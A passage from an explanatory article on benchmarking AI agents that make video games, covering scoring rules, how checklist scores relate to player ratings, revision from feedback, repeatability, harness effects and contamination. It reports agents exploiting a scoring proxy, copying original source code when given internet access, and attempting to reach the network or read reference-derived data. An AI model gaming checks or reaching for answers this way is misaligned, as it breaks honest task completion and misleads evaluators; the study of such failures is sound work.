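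A gate followed by a score combines the two approaches. Here a build must pass the public example and all eight energy cases before it earns anything. Its score is then the share of the other 16 cases that it passes. This build passes 12 of them and scores 75%. A second build, in which the enemies never shoot, shows why the gate is useful:

| Scoring rule | Only the pause is wrong | Enemies never shoot |
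|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0 | 0 |
| Partial credit | 83 | 50 |
| Gate, then score | 75 | 0 |

The second build gets half marks under partial credit because it passes the energy cases, which don't need an enemy to fire, and the scenario in which no enemy should fire. Without negative cases like that scenario, agents could do well with enemies that shoot all the time. Anthropic makes a similar point about testing both when a behaviour should occur and when it shouldn't. However, a build that does nothing will pass every negative case.

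Partial credit can overstate success. One task in *GameEngineBench* is to implement the repeating rounds of a multiplayer match. Five configurations passed nine of its ten tests, but no configuration passed the test that plays a two-round match over a network. A score of 90% would make the feature look nearly finished, even though the match as a whole didn't work.

Pass-or-fail grading can discard useful information. According to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), the benchmark GSO gives no credit for a correct change that speeds up a program by less than the reference solution does. Even half the improvement would probably still help the program's users. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. For example, a support agent that identifies a problem but can't issue the refund has done more than one that fails immediately.

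The scoring rule can greatly change the headline figure. Krsteski and colleagues recalculated stored results under different rules and found that all-pass scoring can put success near zero even when agents pass many individual checks. One benchmark of legal work in their collection uses all-pass scoring with about 60 checks per task. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 60 checks would pass them all about 5% of the time. The scoring rule can also affect the ranking, as the weight given to appearance did in *SWE-Game*.

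*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks written by experts, reports both partial and full credit. Claude Opus 5.5 earned at least 40% of the credit in 83% of its runs and full credit in 26.6%. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 78% and 23.4%. The full-credit rate is more useful to a customer who needs a finished feature, but the partial scores may help a researcher see how the failed runs differ.

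The task writer should choose the rule for the space game before seeing any builds, because afterwards it would be easy to pick a rule that favours a preferred model. Publishing the result for each case also lets readers apply a different rule.

### What this selects for

Each of these steps favours behaviour that is easy to check, but looks, feel and pacing are much of what people want from a game. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the *CraftBench-UE* tasks because their outcomes can be checked, not because they are a representative sample of game development, and that the tasks don't measure visual appeal. If companies train models to do well on such benchmarks, the models may get better at making energy totals and warning lights work correctly but still produce dull games.

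Che and colleagues dropped any mechanic that an agent could implement directly from the brief, and included a task in the benchmark only if a naive solution failed it. The 52.8% therefore measures Claude Opus 5's success on mechanics selected for difficulty, and its success rate on ordinary game rules is probably higher.

A narrow claim can be exact enough to check. Anyone with the build and the tests can confirm or refute the claim "The energy total is correct at every tick in these eight cases". "This is a good space game" is more useful if it's true, but two careful people can disagree about it indefinitely. Evaluators can also ask players what they think, and the choices that the task left open, such as the artwork, the flight paths and the levels, are good subjects for those questions.

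The scores for rules and fun should stay separate, because two games with the same average can need very different work from a developer. Suppose the build with the faulty pause scores 83 for its rules under partial credit, and twelve players give it an average of 41 out of 100 for fun. The average of the two scores is 62, the same as for a build that scored 41 for its rules and 83 for fun.

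## Whether checkable scores agree with players

If the games with correct rules were nearly always the ones that players liked, evaluators could save a lot of time by skipping the players. Results from two 2026 benchmarks seem to conflict on this. In the generation track of *GameXpert-Bench*, automatic scores for what a game does correlated at 0.898 with human scores for how it looks and plays. In *AAAWorld*, the rank correlation between automatic checklist scores and players' ratings was only 0.174, and it was 0.025 among builds that scored at least 80 on the checklist.

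The high figure compares 15 model averages, while the low one compares 979 individual builds. This difference matters more than the type of correlation. The first figure is an ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the other two compare only the order. That doesn't explain the gap, because the rank correlation in *GameXpert-Bench* is also high, at 0.832.

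### Where the scores come from

The generation track of *GameXpert-Bench* gives each model 97 short briefs and an empty folder. After all 15 models had finished, an agent went through their games and listed everything that could happen in them. People turned the list for each game into a checklist of core and bonus events. In the number puzzle *2048*, merging two equal tiles is a core event, and swiping on a touch screen is a bonus event. A testing agent finds the code for each event, then plays the game and gives credit only if the event works. The automatic score is the average of the core and bonus scores. People separately score the game's visual quality and the experience of playing it, and the human score is the average of those two.

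*AAAWorld* uses the same checklist for every game. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, opens the build in a browser and gives it zero if it fails any of six basic conditions, such as showing a picture that isn't blank. It then grades up to 41 items worth 100 points in total. Starting up, drawing the scene and getting into play are worth 40 points, and the controls are worth 20. Basic play, feedback on the rules and the cycle from start to finish are worth 33. No item assesses whether the levels are well designed or the game is interesting.

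The 979 builds averaged 84.84 on this checklist and 39.86 in the players' ratings. Nearly three quarters of them scored 80 or more on the checklist, which left little room to separate good games from mediocre ones.

| Builds in *AAAWorld* | Number | Rank correlation with players | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 979 | 0.174 | 0.087 to 0.260 |
| First attempts at the 120 tasks in three tiers | 472 | 0.192 | 0.103 to 0.278 |
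| The separate 15-task set, including revisions | 507 | 0.034 | −0.055 to 0.134 |
| Checklist score of 80 or more | 715 | 0.025 | −0.070 to 0.116 |
| Checklist score of 90 or more | 429 | −0.078 | −0.218 to 0.076 |
| Checklist score of 95 or more | 46 | −0.351 | −0.595 to 0.058 |

The last two figures are negative, but their intervals include zero, so they don't show that players dislike games with very high checklist scores. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the low figures because, as with the trained reviewer, a perfect predictor would still have reached about 0.85.

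### What averaging does to a correlation

A build's score depends partly on how good the model generally is and partly on accidents of that build, such as a lucky camera angle or an annoying sound. When a benchmark averages the scores of 97 games, most of these accidents cancel out, so the average mainly reflects the model's general ability.

The effect can be calculated. Let *v* be the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between models, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for the automatic and the human scores. Let *g* be the correlation between the models' general levels on the two scores, and *b* the correlation between the parts that are particular to each build. For individual builds, the correlation is

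*r*₁ = *vg* + (1 − *v*)*b*

and for averages over *n* builds per model it is

*r*ₙ = (*vg* + (1 − *v*)*b*/*n*) / (*v* + (1 − *v*)/*n*)

If *v* is 0.15, *g* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.05 (invented values), the correlation is about 0.19 for individual builds and 0.90 for averages over 97 builds, close to the two published results. The same checks and players could therefore have produced both results.

The two benchmarks used different checklists, games, models and raters, so averaging may account for only part of the gap. Still, the formula shows that their results don't contradict each other.

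The correlation also depends on which models are included. If the models in the example differed twice as much in ability, *v* would rise to about 0.41 and the correlation for individual builds to 0.42, even though the checklist would be no better at judging any particular game. By a count from the published figures, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 made about three quarters of the 979 builds in *AAAWorld*. Because so many builds came from two strong models, the scores had less variation in ability to detect. But this can't be the main reason for the low correlation, because the 472 first attempts come from eight models and their correlation is still only 0.192.

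The published averages in *GameXpert-Bench* show the opposite effect. Claude Opus 5, at the top, has an automatic score of 83.2 and a human score of 76.4. Seed-2.1-pro, at the bottom, has an automatic score of 44.6 and a human score of 52.8. Models this far apart raise the correlation across all 15 models. Nine of the 15 have automatic scores between 55 and 65, and among those nine the correlation, calculated from these averages, is about 0.08 (0.27 by rank). Nine models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the result gives no reason to trust the automatic score for choosing between models of similar ability.

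People also find close comparisons hard. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of long answers to research questions, found that when systems were close in quality, experts agreed less with one another and automatic evaluators agreed less with experts. The gap between averages and single outputs also predates AI-made games. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites a 2017 finding that automatic measures of generated text were better at comparing systems than at comparing sentences.

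### Builds that fail on both scores

The same calculation can be tried on averages from *AAAWorld*. In its easiest tier, eight models each attempted 30 tasks:

| Model | Builds that passed the six conditions | Checklist | Players' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 81.95 | 46.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 86.75 | 40.94 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 73.62 | 37.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 | 52.98 | 29.17 |
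| Kimi K3 | 27 | 67.33 | 28.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 | 71.87 | 26.85 |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 | 60.43 | 24.45 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 21 | 50.98 | 13.66 |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is about 0.81. The benchmark does not report this figure, but it can be calculated from the table. The squared rank differences add up to 16, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 16 / (8 × 63). The correlation is weak across individual builds but strong across models, apparently because each model's scores are averaged.

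Part of the change, however, comes from how failed builds are counted. The averages count a build that fails the six conditions as zero on both scores, while the figure of 0.174 leaves such builds out. Every failure makes the two columns look more alike. Averaging over only the working builds lowers the correlation between the averages to about 0.45. Claude Opus 5 moves the most. Its working builds have the lowest checklist average of the eight models, at about 69, but the third-highest rating from players, at about 38.

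Conversely, putting all 31 failed builds back into the comparison of individual builds would raise 0.174 to roughly 0.25. Neither way of counting is wrong. A blank page is a bad game to the customer who receives it, and the checklist is good at detecting that. But much of the agreement behind the 0.81 figure is about which models deliver a working game at all.

A judge can also rank systems well while misjudging many details. In *OCTAVE*, a benchmark of 180 browser games, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model decide from the source code alone whether each game met its requirements. People and the model agreed on 149 of 241 requirements (62%). Most disagreements were over features that people considered satisfactory and the model rejected. Yet across eight systems, the pass rates given by people and by the model had a rank correlation of 0.95. The model was too strict with all the systems,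 which lowered their scores without changing their order much.

### Ranking models and choosing between two builds

A company choosing which model to pay for needs to know which one will usually make better games, while a player or client with two finished games needs to know which of those two is better. Counting pairs puts both problems on the same scale.

| Comparison | Pairs in the same order on both scores |
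|---|---|
| Models in *GameXpert-Bench* | 85% |
| Models in the easiest tier of *AAAWorld* | 82% |
| The nine middle models in *GameXpert-Bench* | 62% |
| Individual builds in *AAAWorld* | About 56% |
| Individual builds with a checklist score of 80 or more | About 51% |

The first three rows are counts from the published averages, excluding tied pairs. The last two are derived from Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.116 for all builds and 0.017 for those scoring 80 or more. Ordering pairs at random would give 50% agreement on average.

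The last two rows mix builds for different tasks, which makes the problem harder than a client's choice between builds for the same request. Players compared each build with a particular commercial game, so a rating of 40 may not mean quite the same for a card game as for a racing game. Comparing two builds for the same request is a fairer test. Liu and colleagues found much better agreement in such comparisons using their own automatic score, though agreement also fell when the scores were close.

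In *AAAWorld*, players and the checklist disagreed about two rooftop brawling games modelled on *Gang Beasts*. Players preferred GPT-6 Astra's version, while Claude Opus 5.5's scored higher on the checklist. At the opening countdown, Astra's version shows the whole rooftop, and Opus's puts the camera close to the fighters. The checklist can miss this difference because both cameras work, and it has only two points for a usable camera and lighting together.

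Even scores averaged over many tasks can disagree with players. *3D GameDev Arena* has 108 tasks and measures the games in two separate ways. Programs written for each finished game test its rules without analyzing the picture, and people play two games for the same task and vote without knowing which model made them. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same for their rules, 59.8 and 59.4, but in the votes their expected win rates against an average opponent were 25.9% and 69.2%. Across all four models in the benchmark, the rank correlation between rules scores and votes is exactly zero. Four models are far too few to establish that there is no relationship, but they are enough to show that averaging doesn't guarantee one.

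The models' debugging habits may explain the difference in votes. According to the benchmark's development logs, Kimi used 63.5% of its debugging commands for type checks and isolated unit tests, which can pass without drawing a single frame. The two OpenAI models used about 90% of theirs for full builds, integration tests and checks in a live browser, where a badly placed camera would show up. But each model used only one harness, and the models differ in many other ways, so the logs can't establish that debugging habits caused the difference.

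### What the people were asked

Some benchmarks report much closer agreement on individual games. *GameAnything* (2026) compared its automatic evaluator with two people on 40 builds and found a correlation of 0.87. The evaluator also ranked six models in the same order as the people. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026), three experienced players marked every criterion for 200 games as passed or failed. The model judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

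In both studies, the human graders used the same rubric as the model, so the results are good evidence that models can apply a written standard, but much weaker evidence that the standard describes what players want. The raters in *AAAWorld* gave their own overall judgement, so they were answering a different question from the testing agent. The low correlation reflects that difference as well as any mistakes the agent made.

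People and model players may not agree closely even when they answer the same questions. *Movie2Game-Bench* (2026) gave both a questionnaire about games adapted from films and found a correlation of 0.60 between their ratings across 100 games. Only one person rated each game, so that person's mood and luck probably lowered the correlation.

### Revising games from four kinds of feedback

All these figures describe games that were already finished. A developer also needs to know what happens when an agent uses the automatic score to improve a game. *AAAWorld* tested this on 15 tasks. GPT-6 Astra built a first version for each task in two harnesses, Codex and OpenCode. It then revised each of the 30 builds over three more rounds, starting again from the same first version for each of four kinds of feedback:

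- **Fixed instructions** were the same whatever the game was like. They asked the agent to extend a mechanic, then to test the game in a browser, then to polish it.
- **The automatic report** listed the checklist score and every deficient or unverified item, with what the testing agent had expected and observed.
- **Developers' comments** were short notes from at least three experienced developers, such as "The level is too simple; improve core gameplay and 3D models."
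- **Players' feedback** consisted of average ratings, overall and for stability, playability, visuals and interaction, with a summary of the players' comments.

That produced 360 revised builds, all of them playable. The table shows the change from the first version to the fourth.

| Feedback | Checklist, Codex | Checklist, OpenCode | Players' rating, Codex | Players' rating, OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
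| Fixed instructions | +1.79 | +2.81 | +0.13 | −0.62 |
| Automatic report | +3.49 | +4.45 | −3.72 | −2.97 |
| Developers' comments | +1.51 | +3.51 | +3.88 | +2.55 |
| Players' feedback | +3.55 | +2.30 | +5.19 | +4.93 |

The automatic report raised the checklist score, as intended, but players thought the games got worse. In Codex, players' feedback raised the checklist score slightly more than the automatic report did.

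The automatic report raised few of the players' low grades and lowered many of their good ones. At the start, 32 of the 120 median grades (four for each of the 30 builds) were below B. After the last round, players' feedback had brought 29 of these up to B or better, developers' comments 26, the fixed instructions 24 and the automatic report seven. The fixed instructions are a useful comparison because some low grades would have recovered by chance. Of the 88 grades that began at B or better, 60 stayed there under the automatic report, compared with 80 under players' feedback. For playability, only nine of 22 stayed there under the automatic report.

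The first versions had already scored about 88 on the checklist. A plausible explanation is that the reports led the agent to work on the last dozen points, which were mostly minor, and that its repairs disturbed controls and timing that players had liked. The experiment didn't test this.

### How much the experiment proves

GPT-6 Astra, which had written the games in this experiment, also produced their automatic scores. It decided how many points each item deserved, including partial credit, so the scores weren't strictly objective. A deterministic test, such as the one for a spike in a platform game, would have given the agent more reliable information about fewer things. The results don't show whether revising from such tests would also lower players' ratings, so they don't establish that objective grading makes games worse.

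The fixed instructions also raised the checklist score, by an average of 2.30 points across the two harnesses compared with 3.97 for the report, so some of the gain did not depend on the report.

Players' feedback had a different kind of advantage, because it closely resembled the final measure. The agent received its average scores on the same overall scale and the same four qualities that players would grade at the end. Without the raters who had commented on earlier versions, the lead of players' feedback over the automatic report shrinks to 3.7 points in Codex and 5.0 in OpenCode. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, although its direction stayed the same. Using medians and correcting for lenient raters, with the earlier commenters included, gives leads of 7.33 in Codex and 3.95 in OpenCode, and the OpenCode lead could be chance (p = 0.131).

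The other two kinds of feedback are less open to this objection. Developers' notes contained no ratings, yet builds revised from them still scored 7.6 and 5.5 points higher than those revised from the report. The fixed instructions contained no opinions of the agent's game, and they left players' ratings almost unchanged, while the report lowered them by 3.35 points on average. That drop is modest, at about a third of the standard deviation between tasks, and was measured on 15 tasks.

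Only GPT-6 Astra made revisions. Another model might change less when given a list of small faults, or fix them without breaking anything else.

Automatic feedback can also raise people's ratings of a game. *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents play a game, diagnose its faults and revise it. Twelve people watched clips of 30 games and rated the games' overall quality from 1 to 5. The first versions averaged 2.38. A repair stage raised the average to 3.27, and a stage that added new gameplay and better art raised it to 3.67.

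On *GameASG-Bench*, whose tests the agents didn't see while they worked, the share of games that passed every test rose from 35.7% to 57.4% after the repairs and didn't change after the upgrade. Repairing broken features improved both measures, while the upgrade improved only the human one. This fits the results in *AAAWorld*, where checks were most informative about games that didn't work.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. Mao and colleagues began with weaker games, and their agents judged appearance and richness as well as correctness. Their system kept a revision only if recordings of play showed an improvement and no serious new fault. It could also generate new artwork with a video model. The raters watched the games without playing them, so better artwork may account for much of the gain.

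### The risk of optimising a stand-in

A proxy is an easily measured stand-in for something that is hard to measure. Checklist scores and counts of passed tests are proxies for a game's quality. How useful a proxy is depends on what people do with it.

Choosing the build with the highest checklist score yields a smaller gain in players' ratings than the score suggests, but still some gain on average, even when the two are only weakly correlated. Suppose an evaluator chooses from 100 builds this way, and both checklist scores and players' ratings roughly follow a bell curve. The chosen build will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the checklist. Its expected lead in players' ratings is that figure multiplied by the correlation, which is about 2.3 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.90 and about 0.4 if it is 0.174.

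Revision is riskier because it creates games that weren't in the original sample. Suppose an agent has time for one more change. It can add a clean restart, worth two points on the checklist, or make the steering feel better, worth none. In the original builds, a clean restart may have indicated a careful agent that had also got the steering right. That connection weakens once an agent adds restarts for the points. If the new code also slows down the controls, the checklist score will rise while the game gets worse.

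This can happen without cheating. In the feedback experiment, working only on the listed faults would be enough. Cheating does occur in other settings. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes 47 contract-analysis cases with a pass rate of 100% under exploitation and 68.1% without it.

A longer checklist reduces the problem without removing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that averaging several measures creates another number to optimise. It also discusses a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, raising one of two scores can lower the other unless at least one of them never changes, and a score that never changes can't guide anyone. In practice, an agent has limited time and can take only certain actions, so a proxy may remain useful for a long time. It still needs to be validated again when agents become stronger or start optimising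 for it.

The usual check is to keep a second measure that the agent never sees. *SpecBench* (2026) divides the improvement on each measure by its starting value and subtracts one result from the other. With the automatic reports in *AAAWorld*, Codex's checklist score rose 4.0% and its players' ratings fell 9.4%. By this calculation, the gap is about 13 percentage points for Codex and about 12 for OpenCode. With players' feedback, the gap is about −9 in both harnesses because the ratings improved more than the checklist score.

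A second measure can also reveal progress that the first doesn't show. In an experiment on training language models, *STAR-GRPO* (2026) reduced the influence of a rubric score whenever another view of the same answer didn't support it. The rubric score ended slightly lower than with the standard method (0.549 compared with 0.564), but an independent judge's score was higher (0.317 compared with 0.271).

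For games, players can provide the second measure, as long as their comments don't also guide the revisions. A developer could ask one group of players what to change and a different group whether the game improved.

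## Realism against repeatability

Each new group of players might judge the same build differently, whereas a program that reads the game's state can give it the same score every time. The model's score can still change, because its next build may be worse or it may do worse on other tasks. Evaluators also usually gain control over a test by leaving out something that real developers face, such as clients who change their minds or slow computers.

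### Three meanings of "repeatable"

People can mean at least three things when they call a benchmark repeatable:

- The same build gets the same verdict when somebody grades it again.
- The same model gets about the same score when it attempts the same tasks again.
- The same models finish in the same order on new tasks.

The 72 tasks in *GameLogicBench* have repeatable verdicts: the same submission, scenario and seed always produce the same result. The models' scores vary all the same. Che and colleagues ran three models three times each:

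| Model | Average score | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 45.4% | 45 | 20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.7% | 35 | 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 34.7% | 37 | 11 |

Qwen solved 25 of the tasks in some attempts but not in others. GLM and Kimi have the same average, but GLM repeated its successes more often. If that difference isn't due to luck, GLM would suit someone who gets only one attempt at a familiar job, while Kimi would suit someone who can run several attempts and test them all.

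The benchmark's best result, 52.78% for Claude Opus 5, comes from one attempt at each task. If *p* is the share of tasks solved and *n* is the number of tasks, the standard error, or typical error due to chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.5278 × 0.4722/72) ≈ 0.059

or 5.9 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 41% to 64%, even though the verdict on every build is exactly repeatable.

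The standard error of a single run combines luck in the attempts with luck in the choice of tasks. For a run at Qwen's average score, it is 5.9 points. Qwen's three scores had a standard deviation of 4.2, which estimates the luck in the attempts. Independent errors add as squares, so the choice of tasks contributes roughly √(5.9² − 4.2²), or 4.1 points. Three attempts at every task would reduce the total error only to a little under five points, and no number of attempts could bring it below 4.1. Four times as many tasks would halve the total error.

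The formula assumes that new tasks resemble the old ones. When they don't, model rankings can change, as *GameSWE*, the benchmark of add-ons for 12 released games, shows. Shen and colleagues ranked seven models within each game and found an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the overall ranking, so the order was usually similar. In *Palworld* the correlation was only 0.13, because the only models to complete any task were Claude Opus 5.5, which came first overall, and Qwen 3.8 27B, which came last.

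GPT-6 Astra scored 61.0%. The 95% interval is 54.0% to 67.7% if only the tasks within each game could have been different, but 46.1% to 75.0% if the games themselves could have been. Opus 5.5's eight-point lead over Astra is also uncertain. Opus solved 20 tasks that Astra failed and failed ten that Astra solved. In one analysis, the lead is between 2.2 and 14.4 points. In another, which corrects for the 21 pairs of models that Shen and colleagues compared, chance could easily explain the split (p = 0.39).

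### The harness is part of the score

Che and colleagues also ran four models in more than one harness:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 44.44% | 29.17% | 26.39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.67% | 34.72% | 34.72% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.50% | 31.94% | Not tested |
| Kimi-K3 | 36.11% | 22.22% | 26.39% |

Qwen's highest and lowest scores differ by 18 points, or 13 tasks. Each score comes from one run, but two runs of the same set-up would typically differ by about six points, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Which model scores higher also depends on the harness. Qwen scores three points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code but eight points lower in Codex.

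One possible reason is that Qwen took an average of 58 turns per task in Claude Code and only 14 in Codex. But Sol's turns also fell by about two thirds, and its score fell much less. In the repair track of *GameXpert-Bench*, Sol did slightly better in Codex (29.1) than in Claude Code (26.7), and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same in both. Because the harness affects models differently, no standard correction could remove its effect.

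An evaluator can run every model in the same harness, which makes the conditions equal but may suit some models better than others. Running each model in its maker's harness is closer to what customers buy, but then nobody can tell how much of a difference in results comes from the model rather than the harness. *GameEngineBench* mostly uses the makers' harnesses.

An agent's score also depends on its tools and the required file format. *CraftBench-UE*, by Wu and colleagues, includes ten pairs of tasks with the same gameplay and the same runtime tests. One version of each task requires C++ code and the other Blueprint, Unreal Engine's visual scripting system. The agents' completion rate was higher on the C++ versions, by 30.0 percentage points with one set of editor tools and 42.9 with the other. A single score for making games in Unreal would hide that difference.

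### What control leaves out

A fixed specification, like those in *WebGameBench*, gives every model the same target, but real clients often change their minds once they have played a first version. The optimisation track of *GameXpert-Bench* is a compromise. It has 17 playable games, each with six requests for improvement, and the agent carries out each request on its own previous version. Every agent gets the same requests in the same order, whatever it has built so far. If an agent makes the game far too hard at the second request, the third request stays the same.

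The fixed order also makes the results harder to interpret. Average scores fell from 77.3 for the first request to 63.9 for the third, then rose to 82.0 for the sixth. The sixth request always concerned sound, while the third often concerned game balance, so scores may have risen because the agents found the later requests easier.

For some models, scores on this track varied greatly between runs. Across three rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores stayed within 0.13 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's spread over 36 points. A single error can ruin a whole game, which may explain part of the spread. MiniMax-M3 once left out a closing tag in a web page, which produced a blank screen and hid the rest of its work.

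A self-contained browser game needs no outside service, so nothing beyond the evaluator's computer can change the result between attempts. But testing such a game doesn't show how online play works, where two players may see different things. In 71 of its 110 tasks, *GameEngineBench* runs a server and at least one player's copy of the game on the same computer, and they exchange messages through Unreal's networking system. Checking another player's copy added realism and exposed failures in 64 of the 348 submissions that had passed every test of a single copy. The messages never cross the internet, though, so the tests can't show how a game handles long delays or lost data.

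Fixed time steps make exact replays possible, but they hide poor performance, because a game that stutters at ten frames per second can pass as easily as a smooth one. Unreal doesn't advance in fixed steps, so the tests in *GameEngineBench* wait for a condition to become true within a time limit instead of checking one exact frame. *GameEngineBench* regraded all 1,210 submissions on fresh machines, and ten of 11,307 individual test results changed but no verdict did, so running in real time reduced repeatability very little. However, the benchmark turns off drawing in all but six tasks, so it would also miss most stuttering.

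Small projects are quick to run and contain few features that might interfere with a test. In *GameLogicBench*, the games used for isolated mechanics average about 316 lines, while the larger projects average about 17,600. But an agent working on a small project avoids the work of understanding unfamiliar code, which is a large part of many programmers' jobs.

It also spares the agent from having to make all the parts of a game work together. *From Code to Playable Systems* (2026) tests complete games, made with any engine, by sending real player input and reading the game's state through a required interface. Agents working alone produced games that reached the ending in only 16% of runs. Engineers working with coding agents produced reference games that scored near the maximum, so the tasks were possible.

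Evaluators must also decide whether to supply the artwork. If every agent gets the same pictures and sounds, differences in the results come mainly from programming and design, but the supplied art limits which games the agent can make and leaves its artistic ability untested. The generation track of *GameXpert-Bench* supplies no art. This is closer to the situation of a hobbyist who has only a coding agent than to that of a studio where artists provide the characters. A low visual score there doesn't show how well the agent would do with a professional's drawings.

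### Commercial games with fixed versions

*GameSWE* runs its tests in the real games, but Shen and colleagues fix the exact versions of each game, the add-on, any other add-ons it needs and the testing software. Changing any of these creates a new version of the task. If something other than the submission stops a run, such as a faulty test set-up, they rerun it once with the same code and settings, but they never rerun a valid failure.

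Players often install unrelated add-ons together, which the main benchmark doesn't test. Shen and colleagues therefore ran a trial in four games, loading three popular add-ons beside each submission. The results were identical in 266 of the 269 comparisons in which all three add-ons had loaded. The other three results changed only because the testing software attributed an error message to the submission. Leaving out unrelated add-ons seems to have made the benchmark only slightly less realistic, at least for these games and add-ons.

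The agent can't open the game, which is a larger departure from normal work. A person writing an add-on for *Stardew Valley* would start the game, try the add-on and fix whatever went wrong. Opus 5.5's 69.0% measures how often its code works without this testing, and the model would probably do better with access to the game. Each model made only one attempt per task, so nobody knows how much the scores would change on a second attempt.

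Fixed versions gradually lose realism as well. After a game updates, an add-on that succeeded in the fixed version may no longer work in the version players use. To repeat the results, an outside laboratory also needs the old versions of 12 games, some of which are sold commercially.

### Paid work judged by people

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards realism. It contains 240 projects, most of them paid freelance work, in fields that include game development, architecture and video production. Each project has a written brief, any files the worker needed and the professional's finished work. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

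Three people compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Typical failures included web games that worked but had poor graphics.

In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to the required standard. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The standard error of the 41.3% is about 3.2 points, so chance in the choice of projects can't explain Fable's lead. These figures cover all kinds of remote work, so they don't show how often the models would satisfy someone who had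 ordered a game. The benchmark doesn't prescribe a harness, so part of the rise since 2025 may come from better tools.

Raters agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept the work, but the agents they were judging almost always failed. Two raters who each accepted 2.9% of the work at random would agree just as often, since 0.971² + 0.029² ≈ 0.944. The real raters weren't necessarily guessing, but the figure is little evidence of how well they agree on work that might deserve to pass.

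When the raters judged which of two agents came closer to completing a project, or whether the agents were tied, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They rarely chose opposite winners (5.9%), so most disagreements were about whether to call a tie.

With acceptance rates near 41%, raters choosing at random would agree only about 52% of the time, so a new measurement would be more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced raters and longer evaluations to counter this.

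Even this benchmark excludes the many freelance projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client, so an agent can't earn credit for asking a sensible question about an unclear brief.

### Copied code and remembered games

Realistic tasks often come from existing software, and an agent may be able to find the original. Twenty of the tasks in *GameLogicBench* come from open-source projects with the required feature removed. Che and colleagues gave five combinations of model and harness open access to the internet on the tasks set in existing projects. Four retrieved the original source code and scored higher than they had with the network closed. A manual check of some of the records showed that agents had copied the code directly.

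Programmers routinely find and reuse open-source code when the licence allows it, so closing the network removes a real skill from the test. But a programming benchmark shouldn't give a model full marks for downloading the answer. Che and colleagues therefore base the benchmark's scores only on closed-network runs.

A closed network needs checking too. In *GameEngineBench*, agents tried to reach the internet 274 times, and every attempt failed. *GameEngineBench* also reports that a shared store of graphics data might have held material compiled from the reference solutions. One agent tried to read such data but couldn't, and its submission failed.

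Cutting off network access doesn't remove what a model learned in training. *GameXpert-Bench* piloted its repair track on 50 open-source games and saw signs that models were recalling the original code instead of working out the repair from the game's behaviour. The track therefore uses unpublished levels, which the authors keep private.

Another way to look for memorisation is to compare old bugs with new ones. Some repair tasks in *GameSWE* restore an old bug by undoing a fix that was public online, while others contain a bug that Shen and colleagues invented. Across the seven models, agents succeeded in 58.7% of attempts at the public bugs and 63.5% of attempts at the invented ones. Memorised fixes should have helped with the public bugs, so this result is mildly reassuring, but the invented bugs may have been easier.

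### Secret tasks and outside checks

Keeping a task secret protects its scores because developers can't train on it, deliberately or by accident. But outsiders can't check whether its instructions are ambiguous or its tests reject good solutions, and published benchmarks have had both faults.

The secrecy of *GameXpert-Bench* matters more because its authors work at Tencent, which also makes Hy3, one of the models they rank. Hy3 came 16th of 17 for repair, which does not suggest favouritism, but readers have to trust the paper's account of the games and tests. Secrecy is also seldom complete, since testing a commercial model normally means sending the task to the company that operates the model.

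*GameEngineBench* releases its hidden tests, verdicts and mutants, so other researchers can look for mistakes and regrade any saved submission. But future models may train on that material, and a higher score next year might then reflect familiarity with the tests.

The *Remote Labor Index* keeps 230 projects private and publishes ten, along with the software that raters use. Readers can judge the kind of work and try the rating procedure, but they can't tell from ten examples whether the other 230 are fair. An independent auditor with access to all the projects could check them without publishing them. Shen and colleagues plan to keep adding games to *GameSWE*, which would supply tasks that older models couldn't have been trained on, though scores from different versions won't be directly comparable.

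### What grading costs

Realistic grading requires people's time or expensive models. Che and colleagues cite WebCompass, a web programming benchmark, where the model judge that agrees best with people costs $4.66 per sample. The totals below are calculated from published figures.

| Benchmark | Cost of grading | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| WebCompass | $4.66 per sample | $7,100 for 1,526 tasks, at one sample each |
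| *WebGameBench* | Up to two hours of a testing agent's time per game | Up to 222 hours for 111 games |
| *AAAWorld* | About 20 minutes of play per build | 321 hours for 979 builds |
| *Remote Labor Index* | Three raters for about 11 minutes each | 137 hours for one agent's 240 projects |

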